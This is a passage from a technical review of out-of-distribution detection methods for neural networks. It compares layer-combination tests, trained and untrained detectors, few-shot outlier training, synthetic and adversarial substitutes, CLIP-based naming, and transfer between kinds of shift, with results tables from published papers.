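In an invented layer with 100 independent channels, one channel has a p-value of 0.0001 and the rest are unremarkable. Simes's test gives the layer a p-value of 0.0001 × 100 = 0.01, which is still quite small. In Fisher's test, the unusual channel adds 18.4 to the total, where an ordinary one adds 2 on average. But the total over 100 ordinary channels has a standard deviation of 20, so the extra 16.4 is easy to miss. Simes's test is therefore better for detecting a few large deviations, and Fisher's for many small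 ones. Neither would help much with the 80-channel toy model, where the shifts are few and small.

With channel maxima, using Simes's test within layers gave an average TNR95 of 96.4%, compared with 95.3% when using Fisher's test both within and across layers. The small difference is further evidence that the shifts in these benchmarks are not confined to a few channels.

The standard formula for Fisher's test assumes that p-values are independent, which they aren't when layers are correlated. Haroush and colleagues instead compare the combined score with its distribution on ID images. This keeps the false-alarm rate under control, but the correlations still make the score noisier, which weakens detection. They suspect this is why their method did worse than Gram matrices on DenseNet, where each layer also receives the outputs of earlier ones. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data and SVHN as the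 OOD data, their method had a TNR95 of 83.7% on DenseNet, compared with 89.3% for Gram matrices. On ResNet, their method did better, with 89.7% compared with 80.8%.

This approach has the advantage of guaranteeing a limit on false alarms. Its final step computes a p-value by comparing an image's combined score with the scores of ID images held out from the network's training. If new normal inputs come from the same distribution as the held-out images, flagging p-values of 5% or less produces false alarms on at most 5% of normal inputs, on average over possible held-out sets and new inputs.

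Strictly, this limit applies when the method checks the image against every class and keeps the highest p-value. If it checks only the class that the network predicts, the limit is

false-alarm rate ≤ α × (accuracy) + (1 − accuracy)

where α is the chosen threshold. For a classifier with 95% accuracy and a 5% threshold, this comes to 9.75%. The benchmark scores come from a version calibrated on training images, so the guarantee does not cover them, although Haroush and colleagues found that using held-out images made little difference to detection.

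The guarantee can also apply to trained detectors, because the calibration step is a form of conformal prediction, which can use any score. A logistic regression's output could have the same guarantee if some ID images were set aside for calibration. The guarantee does not cover how many OOD inputs the method catches.

### Which layers should count most?

The best layers depend on the shift, as Dong and colleagues found with SVHN and CIFAR-100. Sastry and Oore built detectors from one block of layers at a time and found the early blocks much more informative than later ones, especially in networks trained on CIFAR-100. They tested mostly on far-OOD datasets.

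Haroush and colleagues tested the trade-off directly by changing the weight of the last layer in Fisher's test and sharing the remainder equally among the other layers. These are their results for a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10:

| Weight on the last layer | CIFAR-100, AUROC | SVHN, AUROC | SVHN, TNR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 83.0% | 99.8% | 99.0% |
| 10% | 84.4% | 99.7% | 98.9% |
| 25% | 86.1% | 99.3% | 97.3% |
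| 50% | 86.2% | 96.9% | 85.0% |
| 75% | 85.8% | 91.8% | 54.5% |

With equal weights for all layers, the AUROC on CIFAR-100 was about 82%. Moving a quarter of the weight to the last layer raised it by about four points, with little loss on SVHN. Moving more weight there hardly improved the CIFAR-100 result, and the detector began to miss many SVHN images.

This fits the toy model. The early layers contribute mostly noise when detecting CIFAR-100 images, so reducing their weight helps, but they carry much of the signal when detecting house numbers. No fixed set of weights is best for both, but a detector trained on examples of the expected shift can learn suitable ones.

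Relying entirely on the last layer is risky. The classifier's top confidence, which comes from that layer, had an AUROC of 86.4% on the same CIFAR-100 test, better than the equal-weight combination. But when a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100 was tested on detecting random noise, top confidence scored 36.7%, worse than chance, while the equal-weight combination scored 100%.

Text classifiers also seem to spread useful information across their layers. *Unsupervised Layer-wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection* (2023) combined the OOD scores of all the layers in a text encoder without training on OOD examples. The combination beat an oracle that used the test results to pick the best single layer for each task. The output layer, the usual choice, was often not the best. This is good evidence for using many layers, but the comparison with the oracle tests layer selection rather than trained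 weights.

### The same kind of distance, combined in different ways

The Mahalanobis method allows a closer comparison of trained and untrained combinations. Lee and colleagues weight the layers' distances with a logistic regression. Haroush and colleagues convert the same kind of distance to a p-value at each layer and combine the p-values with Fisher's test, using equal weights and no OOD examples.

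The table gives the TNR95 for a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-100. The figures for weights trained on real OOD images come from Sastry and Oore, who list them for Lee and colleagues' method. TinyImageNet here means 10,000 photographs from 200 ImageNet classes, shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels.

| OOD test set | Weights trained on the same OOD set | Weights trained on adversarial images | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
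| SVHN | 91.9% | 41.9% | 22.9% |
| TinyImageNet | 90.9% | 70.3% | 87.6% |
| Shrunken LSUN | 90.9% | 56.6% | 90.1% |

Trained weights beat a simple average by 69 points on SVHN but by less than one on LSUN when the training examples came from the real OOD dataset. When adversarial images replaced those examples, trained weights still did better on SVHN but scored 17 points lower than the average on TinyImageNet and 34 lower on LSUN. Training can therefore make a detector worse than a simple average if the training examples don't reflect the real OOD data.

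The comparison is not exact because both trained versions also slightly change the pixels of each image to sharpen the distances, while the equal-weight version does not. Haroush and colleagues also list a second set of results for the adversarially trained version, with 66.5% on SVHN, 56.7% on TinyImageNet and 38.4% on LSUN. These differ a good deal from the first set, but in both sets the trained weights do better than equal weights on SVHN and worse on the other two.

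A newer result suggests that an untrained method might do well on near-OOD data too. *DNN Layers Features Reduction for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Kibinda-Moukengue, Baussard and Beauseroy, 2025) proposes a method that also begins with the p-values of channel maxima. For each class, it estimates how common each p-value is among training images and adds up the logarithms of these estimates over a layer's channels, which gives one number per class. It then measures how far the image's list of numbers is from those of its five nearest training images, converts this distance to a p-value, and multiplies the p-values of all layers.

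With a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10, Kibinda-Moukengue and colleagues' untrained rule reached an AUROC of 97.1% against CIFAR-100. Dong and colleagues' perceptron reached 95.6% after training on real CIFAR-100 images, with both means and variances as input. But Kibinda-Moukengue and colleagues also reran Haroush and colleagues' method and obtained 96.4%, compared with about 82% in the original paper. Weaker networks in other papers do not obviously explain this gap, since Kibinda-Moukengue and colleagues obtained 89.1% for the Mahalanobis method, close to the 88.2% that Sastry and Oore list. The gap of about 14 points between two runs of the same method is much larger than the 0.7 points between the untrained rule and the rerun. Until someone explains it, the 97.1% is weak evidence that untrained rules can match trained ones on near-OOD data.

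### Equal weights when examples are scarce

The psychologist Robyn Dawes argued in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) that equal weights often predict about as well as weights fitted by regression, and can do better when the sample is small. Weights fitted to a small sample partly reflect its noise, which equal weights avoid because they aren't estimated from the data.

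Dawes's argument assumes that the predictors are on a common scale and that someone knows which direction each one points. The plain NMD average meets neither condition, because it uses raw differences and ignores their signs. His results therefore support scaling the channels first more than they support the plain average.

Bickel and Levina (2004) studied linear classifiers with many more variables than examples, as in a detector with 8,000 channels and a few dozen images. They showed that a classifier that estimates all the correlations between variables can be no better than guessing, while one that treats the variables as independent can do much better. The simpler classifier still learns a separate weight for each variable, so their result supports simple training more than equal weights.

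Even without OOD training, the Mahalanobis method can fail when it has too many values to estimate. Haroush and colleagues gave each CIFAR-100 class its own covariance matrix instead of sharing one among all the classes. Each class has only 500 training images, while a layer can have 512 channels. On ResNet-34, the TNR95 fell to 0.0% on SVHN, TinyImageNet and LSUN. Keeping only a random quarter of the channels, which greatly reduces the number of values to estimate, raised it to 41.5%, 82.9% and 82.8%.

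## How many out-of-distribution examples does the detector need?

Ten OOD images can be enough to train a small detector, but in another case the detector still makes many mistakes after training on 6,000 examples. Most of the difference comes from the frozen network. If its features already separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs, the detector can learn the boundary from a few examples. Otherwise, adding examples improves it only slowly.

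Dong and colleagues tested NMD on a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10, using 25 ID and 25 OOD images. It beat all four other methods: the Mahalanobis distance, Gram matrices, the energy score and ODIN, Liang and colleagues' refinement of top confidence. The paper shows the results in a bar chart, so the ranking is clearer than the margins. The Gram method was given 50 ID images because it doesn't use OOD ones, and the energy score was tested without its usual retraining because 50 images are too few for that.

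The perceptron overfitted slightly, so Dong and colleagues recommend logistic regression when examples are this scarce. Even logistic regression involves fitting about 8,000 weights from 50 images. But the 25 ID images are used only to train the detector. The underlying network had already been trained on 50,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, which its stored channel means summarise.

### Ten images on top of a large pre-trained network

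The most detailed counts come from Fort and colleagues. They had in mind teams willing to collect a few known outliers, and systems whose operators add each newly discovered outlier to the training data. Their main network is a Vision Transformer with a ResNet as its first stage, pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, a set of labelled photographs in about 21,000 categories. They fine-tuned the whole network on CIFAR-100, froze it, and took its embedding of each image, which is the list of numbers the network produces just before its final layer.

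On these embeddings they trained a linear classifier with 110 outputs, one for each CIFAR-100 class and one for each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, which here are the OOD data. The confidence that an image is ID is the sum of the softmax probabilities of the 100 ID classes:

p(ID) = p₁ + p₂ + … + p₁₀₀

With one image per OOD class, the training set has 50,000 ID images and ten OOD images, and a classifier could almost ignore the ten. Fort and colleagues therefore repeat each OOD image by the factor

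(ID images / OOD images) × (OOD classes / ID classes) = (50,000 / 10) × (10 / 100) = 500

Each OOD class then counts as much in training as an ID class, which has 500 images. An L2 penalty on large weights limits how closely the classifier can fit those ten repeated images.

The table gives AUROC for both directions, with the total number of OOD images beside the number per class.

| OOD images per class | CIFAR-100 as ID: total OOD images | Fine-tuned | Not fine-tuned | CIFAR-10 as ID: total OOD images | Fine-tuned | Not fine-tuned |
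|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 98.70% | 88.73% | 100 | 98.96% | 94.35% |
| 2 | 20 | 99.02% | 92.94% | 200 | 99.11% | 95.10% |
| 3 | 30 | 99.16% | 93.25% | 300 | 99.17% | 95.60% |
| 10 | 100 | 99.46% | 95.73% | 1,000 | 99.29% | 96.42% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 99.67% | 97.70% | 10,000 | 99.50% | 97.38% |

With CIFAR-100 as ID, the Mahalanobis distance on the same fine-tuned network reaches an AUROC of 96.23% without any OOD examples, which means it misranks 3.77% of ID–OOD pairs. A linear classifier given ten OOD images misranks 1.30%, about two-thirds fewer. Another 990 images lower the error by only about one further percentage point. The improvement over the Mahalanobis distance may not come from the OOD images alone, because the linear classifier is also a different method.

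Some of the remaining errors may come from the datasets rather than the detector. Fort and colleagues looked at the CIFAR-10 images that the Mahalanobis distance rated most familiar and found a fox labelled "cat", a kangaroo labelled "deer", and vans in the "automobile" class that look like the buses in CIFAR-100.

Fine-tuning the network matters more than the number of examples. The detector reached 98.70% with ten images (one per class) on the fine-tuned network, but only 97.70% with a thousand images on the network without fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, the choice of the ten images hardly affected the result, with a standard deviation between runs of 0.08 points, compared with 1.08 points without fine-tuning.

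The number of OOD classes also matters. A hundred OOD images supply ten examples of each CIFAR-10 class but only one of each CIFAR-100 class. With CIFAR-10 as ID and CIFAR-100 as OOD, a hundred images raise the AUROC from 98.52% (the Mahalanobis result) to 98.96%, which closes less than a third of the gap to 100%. With the datasets swapped, the same number of images closes about six-sevenths of the gap. One example per class requires ten times as many images when CIFAR-100 is the OOD dataset.

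### Genomes: 60 examples or 6,000

Fort and colleagues repeated the test on bacterial DNA, where researchers discover new classes every year. The ID data are sequences from ten classes of bacteria discovered before 2011, and the OOD test data come from 60 classes discovered after 2016. Each sequence is 250 letters long. They trained a transformer first to fill in masked letters, then to name the ten known classes. The detector was a perceptron with one hidden layer of 1,024 units.

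Few-shot training raised the AUROC from 76.7% to 88.5%, but the higher score came from training on 100 examples from each of the 60 classes, or 6,000 in all. Even the smallest setting, with one example per class, used 60 examples.

| Examples per OOD class | Total | All outliers in one class | One output per outlier class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 84.4% | 82.2% |
| 2 | 120 | 84.8% | 83.7% |
| 5 | 300 | 86.5% | 85.9% |
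| 10 | 600 | 87.0% | 86.5% |
| 100 | 6,000 | 87.9% | 88.5% |

About two-thirds of the improvement came from the first 60 examples. Pooling the outliers into a single class worked better when there were few of them, probably because the detector could use all 60 examples to learn one boundary, rather than having to learn 60 boundaries from one example each. With 6,000 examples, separate classes worked better, though the differences between the columns are not much larger than the variation between runs. Fort and colleagues also chose the best stage of training by its AUROC on a small validation set, which requires some additional OOD examples that are not included in the count.

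As with images, more data did not make up for weaker features. With the transformer that had not learned the ten bacterial classes, 6,000 examples gave a score of at most 82.2%. With the fine-tuned transformer, just 60 examples gave a higher score than that.

### Learning the weights in the toy model

The toy model of 8,000 independent channels shows why the number varies so much. In its hardest case, 80 channels shift by half a standard deviation on OOD images. Ideal weights then give an AUROC of 99.9%, but a detector has to estimate the weights from examples. A simple way is to subtract the two averages:

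weight of a channel = its mean over m OOD examples − its mean over m ID examples

This is close to what logistic regression with a very strong L2 penalty would learn from two groups of equal size. Each weight contains an error with variance 2/m, and the errors on uninformative channels add noise to every score. With n channels, and S for the sum of the squared shifts,

AUROC ≈ Φ(S / √(2 × (S + 2n/m)))

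Here S is 80 × 0.25 = 20. With 25 examples per side, the noise term 2n/m is 640, much larger than S, so the AUROC is only about 71%. Increasing the number of examples to 500 per side reduces the noise term to 32 and raises the AUROC to about 97%.

| Examples per side | 80 channels shift | 800 channels shift | 8,000 channels shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 87% | over 99.9% |
| 5 | 60% | 99% | over 99.9% |
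| 25 | 71% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 85% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 500 | 97% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

When every channel shifts, a single example per side is enough. Correlated channels would lower these figures, and with a correlation of 0.1 no number of examples could lift the last column above 87%. Even so, the columns differ too much for a fixed rule such as "collect 50 examples", which would be far more than needed in one column and far too few in another.

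Better features can reduce the number of examples the detector needs. If the network had only 100 channels, including the same 80 informative ones, the noise term at 25 examples per side would fall from 640 to 8, and the AUROC would rise from 71% to 99.6%. Fine-tuning a large network may have a similar effect by gathering the relevant differences into a short embedding, though Fort and colleagues did not measure it in this way.

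Regularisation, which means restraining the weights, can also remove noise. With 100 examples per side, if the detector drops every channel whose two averages differ by less than 0.4, it keeps about 61 of the 80 informative channels and about 37 of the other 7,920, and the AUROC rises from 85% to 99%. With 25 examples per side this mostly fails, because the true shift of 0.5 is less than twice the typical error in each weight. Even a cut-off of 0.6 gives an AUROC of only about 74%. Both cut-offs were easy to choose because the true shifts are known in the model. Someone building a real detector would have to choose the cut-off by testing on held-out examples.

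More ID data help up to a point. Knowing the ID average exactly cuts the error variance from 2/m to 1/m, the same reduction as doubling the number of both ID and OOD examples. With 25 OOD examples, this raises the AUROC from 71% to 78%. More ID data can't raise it further, because the remaining error comes from the OOD average.

### Features good enough to need no outliers

If features matter this much, a good enough network might make OOD examples unnecessary. Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026) tested this in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, using DINOv3-L, a large image network, which they left frozen. For the detector, they trained a small diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from data, on embeddings of unlabelled ID images. They then used it to score how typical the embeddings of new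 images were.

With CIFAR-100 as ID and CIFAR-10 as OOD, Barkley and colleagues' detector reached an AUROC of 94.3%. Fort and colleagues' network without fine-tuning needed between 30 and 100 OOD images to do as well. The detectors differ, so this comparison doesn't show exactly how many examples better features can replace. Barkley and colleagues set one parameter, the amount of noise, by testing on a separate pair of datasets, house numbers against photographs of faces, and used that value everywhere afterwards.

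Their broader comparison covers 59 pairings of network and task in vision and language. On weaker networks, whether the diffusion detector or a plain Mahalanobis distance did better depended on the dataset. On the strongest networks, the difference was negligible. A trained detector would then have less to add, at least on the kinds of data these networks handle well.

*Geometry over Density* (2026) takes the opposite approach and reduces each image to two numbers, so that a small set of ID reference images can cover the familiar region. Covering a square 20 units wide with points one unit apart takes about 400 points, though 100 well-chosen images were enough in practice. The same spacing would take 8,000 points in three dimensions and about ten trillion in ten. A linear detector avoids this growth because it only needs to learn a direction, but it can't represent a familiar region with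 a complicated shape.

### One outlier, well or badly chosen

Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues (2022), in *Exposing Outlier Exposure*, reduced the number of training outliers to one. Their experiments concern anomaly detection, where one class, such as "airplane", counts as normal and all the others as anomalies. For each class, they trained a whole image network from scratch on the normal images and on outliers, which were random photographs from a large collection. These outliers did not come from the classes used as anomalies in the test. Because the whole network was trained, it could learn new features from the outliers, which a small detector on a frozen network cannot do.

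On 30 classes of ImageNet, an ordinary two-class network needed about 256 random outliers to beat the previous best AUROC of 91.6%. With the full collection of outliers, it reached 97.7%.

Liznerski and colleagues compared this network with a one-class version that learns to map normal images close to a fixed centre. If d is the distance of an image's output from the centre, the probability that the image is normal is

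p(normal) = e^(−d²)

An ordinary classifier draws a flat boundary in its output space and treats everything on the normal side as normal, however far it is from any normal example. The one-class version treats anything far from the centre as anomalous, even in directions where its training data had no outliers. This helped when there were very few outliers, but the ordinary classifier overtook it at about 8 outliers on CIFAR-10 and about 32 on both ImageNet and a set of bird photographs. *AP-OOD* (2026) uses the same form of loss as the one-class version to detect unfamiliar text, with a large general text collection as the outliers.

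For the single-outlier test, Liznerski and colleagues searched for the best and worst outliers with an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps varying the candidates that score well. With the best outlier for each class, the one-class version averaged 79.3% on ten ImageNet classes, about the same as with 32 random outliers. The ordinary classifier reached 75.5% with its best outliers but fell to 26.3% with its worst, far below chance. With its worst outliers, the one-class version also fell below chance on CIFAR-10, to 43.3%.

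The search used the test scores, so nobody could pick such a good outlier in advance. The practical lesson is that one unlucky example can leave a detector worse than useless. Images with colours similar to the normal class were more common among the worst choices. This seems to conflict with the usual advice to train on outliers close to the ID data, but that advice may hold only when there are more outliers.

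Random outliers were also less helpful in harder settings. When Liznerski and colleagues treated all classes but one as normal, the networks needed more outliers, presumably because a varied normal class is harder to enclose. For photographs of manufactured parts with small defects, the number of random photographs made almost no difference, because pictures of cats and lorries provide little information about defects such as a scratch on a screw. Even with the full collection, the one-class version scored around 70% and the ordinary classifier 66%, while a specialised method reached about 99%.

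### When training overtakes an untrained detector

Someone collecting examples one at a time needs to know when a trained detector becomes better than an untrained one. *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems* (Wheat, v. Mohrenschildt and Habibi, 2026) compared 14 detectors on simulated factory data with two or ten features. With fewer than 20 faulty examples, untrained methods that measure the distance to nearby points did best. Detectors that learn from labelled faults improved sharply at around 30 to 50 faulty examples.

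Adding healthy examples made little difference in most cases, as the toy model would predict. With ten features, Wheat and colleagues also found clear benefits from a hybrid that feeds the scores of several untrained detectors into a trained one. Lee and colleagues' Mahalanobis method has a similar structure.

The simulation used only ten features, all informative, whereas an NMD vector has thousands. *TripletAD* (Wadhwa and Nath, 2026) offers a closer comparison because it trains a small perceptron on frozen embeddings. The perceptron learns from groups of three examples, pulling examples of the same kind together and pushing the others apart. Each group contains at least one anomaly, so if anomalies make up 1% of the training data, each one appears in about a hundred groups per pass. Fort and colleagues repeated OOD images for the same purpose.

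Wadhwa and Nath varied the number of anomalies in training, using recordings of speech that were each represented by 400 numbers. They measured the area under the precision–recall curve, which would be about 1.7% for random scoring on these data.

| Anomalies in training | TripletAD | Best of six other trained methods |
|---|---|---|
| 43 | 39.4% | 27.5% |
| 32 | 31.7% | 24.9% |
| 21 | 25.2% | 19.5% |
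| 10 | 9.3% | 11.2% |

With ten anomalies, the better methods all had similar scores, and the new method was no longer ahead. Every method in the table uses labels, so the table doesn't show how many labelled anomalies are needed before training beats a method without labels. But the score was still rising steeply at 43 anomalies, whereas Fort and colleagues got a near-perfect result from ten images. The individual features in the speech data are weak, and none of them has an AUROC above 67.4% on its own.

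*Rethinking the Unsupervised Paradigm in Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) reports a lower threshold. On two sets of readings, one from computer servers and one from a water-treatment testbed, a trained detector began to outperform untrained ones after five to seven labelled failures and did badly with three or fewer. But each failure can span many readings, so seven failures may contain far more than seven examples.

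People can also end up labelling inputs that turn out not to be OOD. In *Out-of-Distribution Learning with Human Feedback* (2024), people label inputs from a mixed stream. With CIFAR-10 as ID, half the stream was corrupted CIFAR-10 images and a tenth was Textures images, which were the OOD data. The AUROC was 91.3% with 100 labels, 97.5% with 500, 98.3% with 1,000 and 98.9% with 2,000. A random hundred inputs would contain only about ten Textures images, though the method uses a score to choose what to label and may find more. The classifier also changed with the labels, so this is not a test of a small detector alone, but it does show that finding OOD examples can take more effort than using them.

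### Shuffled pictures instead of real outliers

Synthetic outliers take almost no effort to make, so their number is no longer a constraint. Dong and colleagues, for example, used CIFAR-10 images divided into 16 blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, with the blocks shuffled.

The perceptron trained on them had an AUROC of at least 98.8% on all five far-OOD sets, with 99.2% on cropped ImageNet photographs and 99.9% on iSUN, a set of scenes. On CIFAR-100 its AUROC was 90.1%, compared with 95.4% when it was trained on real CIFAR-100 training images. Its TNR95 there was only 63.8%, so it missed more than a third of the images. This was still the best result among the five methods Dong and colleagues compared without real OOD data, two of which retrained the network.

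Shuffling an image's blocks keeps the colours and fine texture inside each block, but breaks up objects and creates sharp seams between blocks. A detector trained on shuffled images probably learns which channels respond to a disturbed layout or unnatural edges. A CIFAR-100 photograph of a beaver has neither fault and differs from CIFAR-10 images only in its subject, so more shuffled images would not teach the detector to recognise that difference.

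*BootOOD* (2025) makes artificial outliers from the features of ID images rather than their pixels, arguing that even a carefully chosen set of real outliers may not match the fine distinctions of a near-OOD task. Artificial outliers may have the same problem, since someone still has to choose the direction in which to alter the features.

### Tuning on adversarial images

Lee and colleagues used a different substitute in a second version of their Mahalanobis detector. They replaced the OOD images in its validation set with adversarial ones, made by changing every pixel by the same small amount in whichever direction increases the classifier's error. These are the AUROCs for networks trained on CIFAR-100:

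| OOD test set | ResNet, tuned on OOD images | ResNet, tuned on adversarial images | DenseNet, tuned on OOD images | DenseNet, tuned on adversarial images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 98.4% | 84.4% | 97.2% | 91.8% |
| TinyImageNet | 98.2% | 87.9% | 97.4% | 97.0% |
| LSUN | 98.2% | 82.3% | 98.0% | 97.9% |

On LSUN, using the substitute lowered the ResNet's AUROC by almost 16 points and the DenseNet's by a tenth of a point. Both networks had the same ID data, so how well the substitute works depends on the network as well as on the shift. The AUROC fell by less than two points in 13 of the 18 combinations of network, ID data and OOD data. The three largest falls are those in the ResNet columns above.

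Lee and colleagues used the validation set to choose both the weights that the logistic regression gave to each layer and how strongly the method nudges each image's pixels before measuring the distances. Because both settings changed together, their results cannot separate the effect of bad weights from that of a badly chosen nudge.

They also state that their method tuned on adversarial images outperforms ODIN tuned on real OOD images. By AUROC, it does so in 13 of the 18 pairings and ties in one. ODIN did much better for the CIFAR-100 ResNet against SVHN, where it reached 93.9% and their method reached 84.4%.

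The later paper *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* (2026) chooses a detector's settings using only the classifier's ID training data, with no substitute dataset. It reports consistent gains for detectors with many settings, but all the tuning methods it compares do about equally well for detectors with few. This would make sense if the main risk is having many settings to get wrong.

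### Using only the names of outlier classes

Fort and colleagues replaced OOD images with words, using CLIP, a network trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions. CLIP turns both pictures and phrases into lists of numbers, and a picture's list lies close to the list for a phrase that describes it. Fort and colleagues compared each image with the names of all the ID and OOD classes, applied the softmax, and added up the probabilities of the ID names. This required no further training and no example images from either dataset.

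| ID data | OOD data | ID names only | With OOD names added |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 69.5% | 94.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 89.2% | 94.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 93.1% | 99.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 96.9% | 99.95% |

For SVHN, the only added name was "number". But the added words have to describe the outliers. When Fort and colleagues added phrases such as "the opposite of" followed by each in-distribution name, the AUROC for CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 dropped to 61.4%, worse than with no added phrases. Someone who can name the likely outliers may therefore need no pictures of them, but this doesn't help with outliers that nobody has thought of.

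For single normal classes, Liznerski and colleagues compared each image with "a photo of a" followed by the class name and with a vaguer phrase, "a photo of something". This gave an average AUROC of 98.5% on CIFAR-10 but only 59.0% on handwritten digits. They also caution that a network's pre-training data may have included images like the test anomalies, in which case the detector did have examples to learn from. However, they note that removing such overlaps from CLIP's training data made little difference on average in its developers' tests.

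In much of the newer work on CLIP, "few-shot" refers to the number of ID images used for training. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) defines few-shot OOD detection as training on a small number of images from the ID classes and no OOD images. The one-shot and eight-shot results in *Adaptive Multi-prompt Contrastive Network for Few-shot Out-of-distribution Detection* (2025) also count labelled ID images, so they aren't comparable with the ten OOD images in Fort and colleagues' test. CLIP methods already score highly without any example images. *Background Prompt for Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that, with ImageNet as ID, a method that uses only the ID class names averages 90.8% over four OOD sets.

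These averages come from everyday photographs, which resemble the images CLIP was trained on. *ICONIC-444* (2026), a collection of 3.1 million industrial images, is a harder case. A CLIP-based method given 16 training images classified the ID images with 78.45% accuracy, noticeably below an ordinary ResNet trained for the task. The CLIP-based method's AUROC also varied widely between OOD sets. For specialised images like these, the class names are of little use to the network, and a team would still have to collect its own examples.

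## Does a detector trained on one kind of shift catch others?

A detector trained on one kind of shift often catches others, sometimes nearly as well as the one it was trained on, but it can also miss them or even rank them as more normal than in-distribution data. In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Neural Networks Using an Early-Layer Output*, Abdelzad, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019) argued that a detector trained on normal and OOD examples would need samples from every OOD distribution, and that training it on only some of them biases it towards those. Experiments with small detectors support the claim about bias, but not the claim that every distribution is needed.

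Their criticism applied particularly to the Mahalanobis method. Lee and colleagues fit a new logistic regression for each OOD dataset, so a test on five datasets uses five detectors, each tuned to its own dataset. Abdelzad and colleagues instead use a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around ID examples without needing any OOD examples. Its input, the average size of each channel's activations, is similar to NMD's but comes from a single layer.

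Choosing that layer still requires OOD data, because Abdelzad and colleagues pick the one with the lowest detection error on an OOD dataset. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, they chose layer 13 whether they used TinyImageNet, LSUN, iSUN or SVHN, so a choice based on any one of these datasets would have suited the other three. They did not try CIFAR-100, where deeper layers help more.

### From a near shift to far ones

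To test transfer, Dong and colleagues trained NMD detectors with CIFAR-10 as ID and CIFAR-100 as the only OOD data, then evaluated them on four other datasets. The table gives the AUROC for five frozen networks. The last column shows results for cropped ImageNet photographs. The paper labels these "ImageNet-C", a name that usually refers to a benchmark of corrupted photographs.

| Network | Cropped LSUN | SVHN | Textures | Cropped ImageNet |
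|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 99.2% | 99.2% | 98.5% | 98.7% |
| ResNet-34, trained without labels | 99.8% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 99.9% |
| VGG-19 | 99.3% | 99.9% | 99.1% | 98.9% |
| Vision Transformer | 98.7% | 99.9% | 98.3% | 98.1% |
| DenseNet | 98.3% | 99.2% | 98.6% | 98.8% |

Every figure is at least 98.1%, so these detectors did not need samples from every distribution. TNR95 varies more, from 89.0% to 99.9%. At the TNR95 threshold, the detector on the Vision Transformer missed about one in nine of the cropped ImageNet pictures.

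But all four datasets are far from CIFAR-10, and methods that use no real OOD data do about as well on them. With the standard ResNet-34, Gram matrices score slightly higher than the CIFAR-100-trained detector on SVHN and cropped ImageNet, and slightly lower on cropped LSUN and Textures. The perceptron trained on shuffled CIFAR-10 images beats the CIFAR-100-trained detector on three of the four. Training on CIFAR-100 evidently did little harm to the detection of far-OOD data, but it may not have helped much either.

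Generalising from far out-of-distribution inputs to near ones should be harder, but Dong and colleagues did not test this with real images. In their closest test, they trained a perceptron on shuffled images, and its AUROC on CIFAR-100 was about five points lower than that of a perceptron trained on CIFAR-100 itself.

### Attacks that reverse the ranking

Lee and colleagues trained detectors on adversarial images from FGSM, the one-step attack they also used for tuning without OOD data, and tested them on three more elaborate attacks. BIM repeats the FGSM step several times, DeepFool searches for the smallest change that alters the predicted class, and CW (Carlini and Wagner) uses numerical optimisation to search for a small change. Each detector was a logistic regression trained on a tenth of the test images and scored on the rest.

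They compared three kinds of input to the regression. Their own method uses the Mahalanobis distance at each layer. Local intrinsic dimensionality, also computed at each layer, estimates how many dimensions an image's nearest neighbours spread across. The simplest detector uses two numbers, the density of training images around the input in feature space and the classifier's top confidence. In each cell below, the first AUROC comes from training the detector on the same attack it is tested on and the second from training it on FGSM, with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data.

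| Input and network | BIM | DeepFool | CW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, ResNet | 99.6% → 98.9% | 91.6% → 78.1% | 95.8% → 93.9% |
| Mahalanobis, DenseNet | 99.8% → 99.5% | 83.4% → 83.4% | 87.3% → 88.0% |
| Local dimensionality, ResNet | 96.3% → 95.4% | 88.5% → 71.9% | 82.2% → 77.5% |
| Local dimensionality, DenseNet | 99.7% → 94.6% | 85.1% → 70.9% | 80.1% → 71.5% |
| Density and confidence, ResNet | 82.3% → 16.2% | 81.1% → 76.8% | 55.9% → 56.3% |
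| Density and confidence, DenseNet | 96.8% → 3.1% | 68.1% → 68.3% | 58.7% → 53.2% |

Across all the networks and in-distribution datasets, training the Mahalanobis detector on FGSM images instead of the attack being tested lowered its AUROC by less than two points in 14 of 18 cases. The four larger drops were all on ResNet. The largest was from 95.7% to 72.2%, on DeepFool images with SVHN as the in-distribution dataset.

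The two-number detector failed differently. On DenseNet, it scored 3.1% on BIM images, far below chance, meaning that it rated the attacked image as more normal than the clean one in about 97% of pairs. Reversing its scores would have given 96.9%, as good as training on BIM directly. The two numbers therefore contained the information needed to detect BIM, but after training on FGSM, the detector ranked the images in reverse.

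A likely reason is that BIM's repeated steps push an image deep into the region of a wrong class, where the classifier is confident and training images are dense. A single FGSM step may instead leave the image where training images are sparse. This detector has only two weights besides its constant, so having few weights does not guarantee transfer.

### The angle between two shifts

A calculation on an idealised detector shows how transfer can succeed, fail or reverse. Each feature statistic varies independently with a standard deviation of 1, as in the toy model, and a shift moves the mean of these statistics by a vector δ. A linear detector trained on many examples of one shift learns the direction of that shift and scores inputs by how far they lie along it.

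Now test this detector on a new shift δ, at an angle θ to the learned direction. If the detector's weights are scaled to have a total length of 1, the average score rises by ‖δ‖ cos θ, where ‖δ‖ is the length of the new shift. The scores have a variance of 1 in both groups, so

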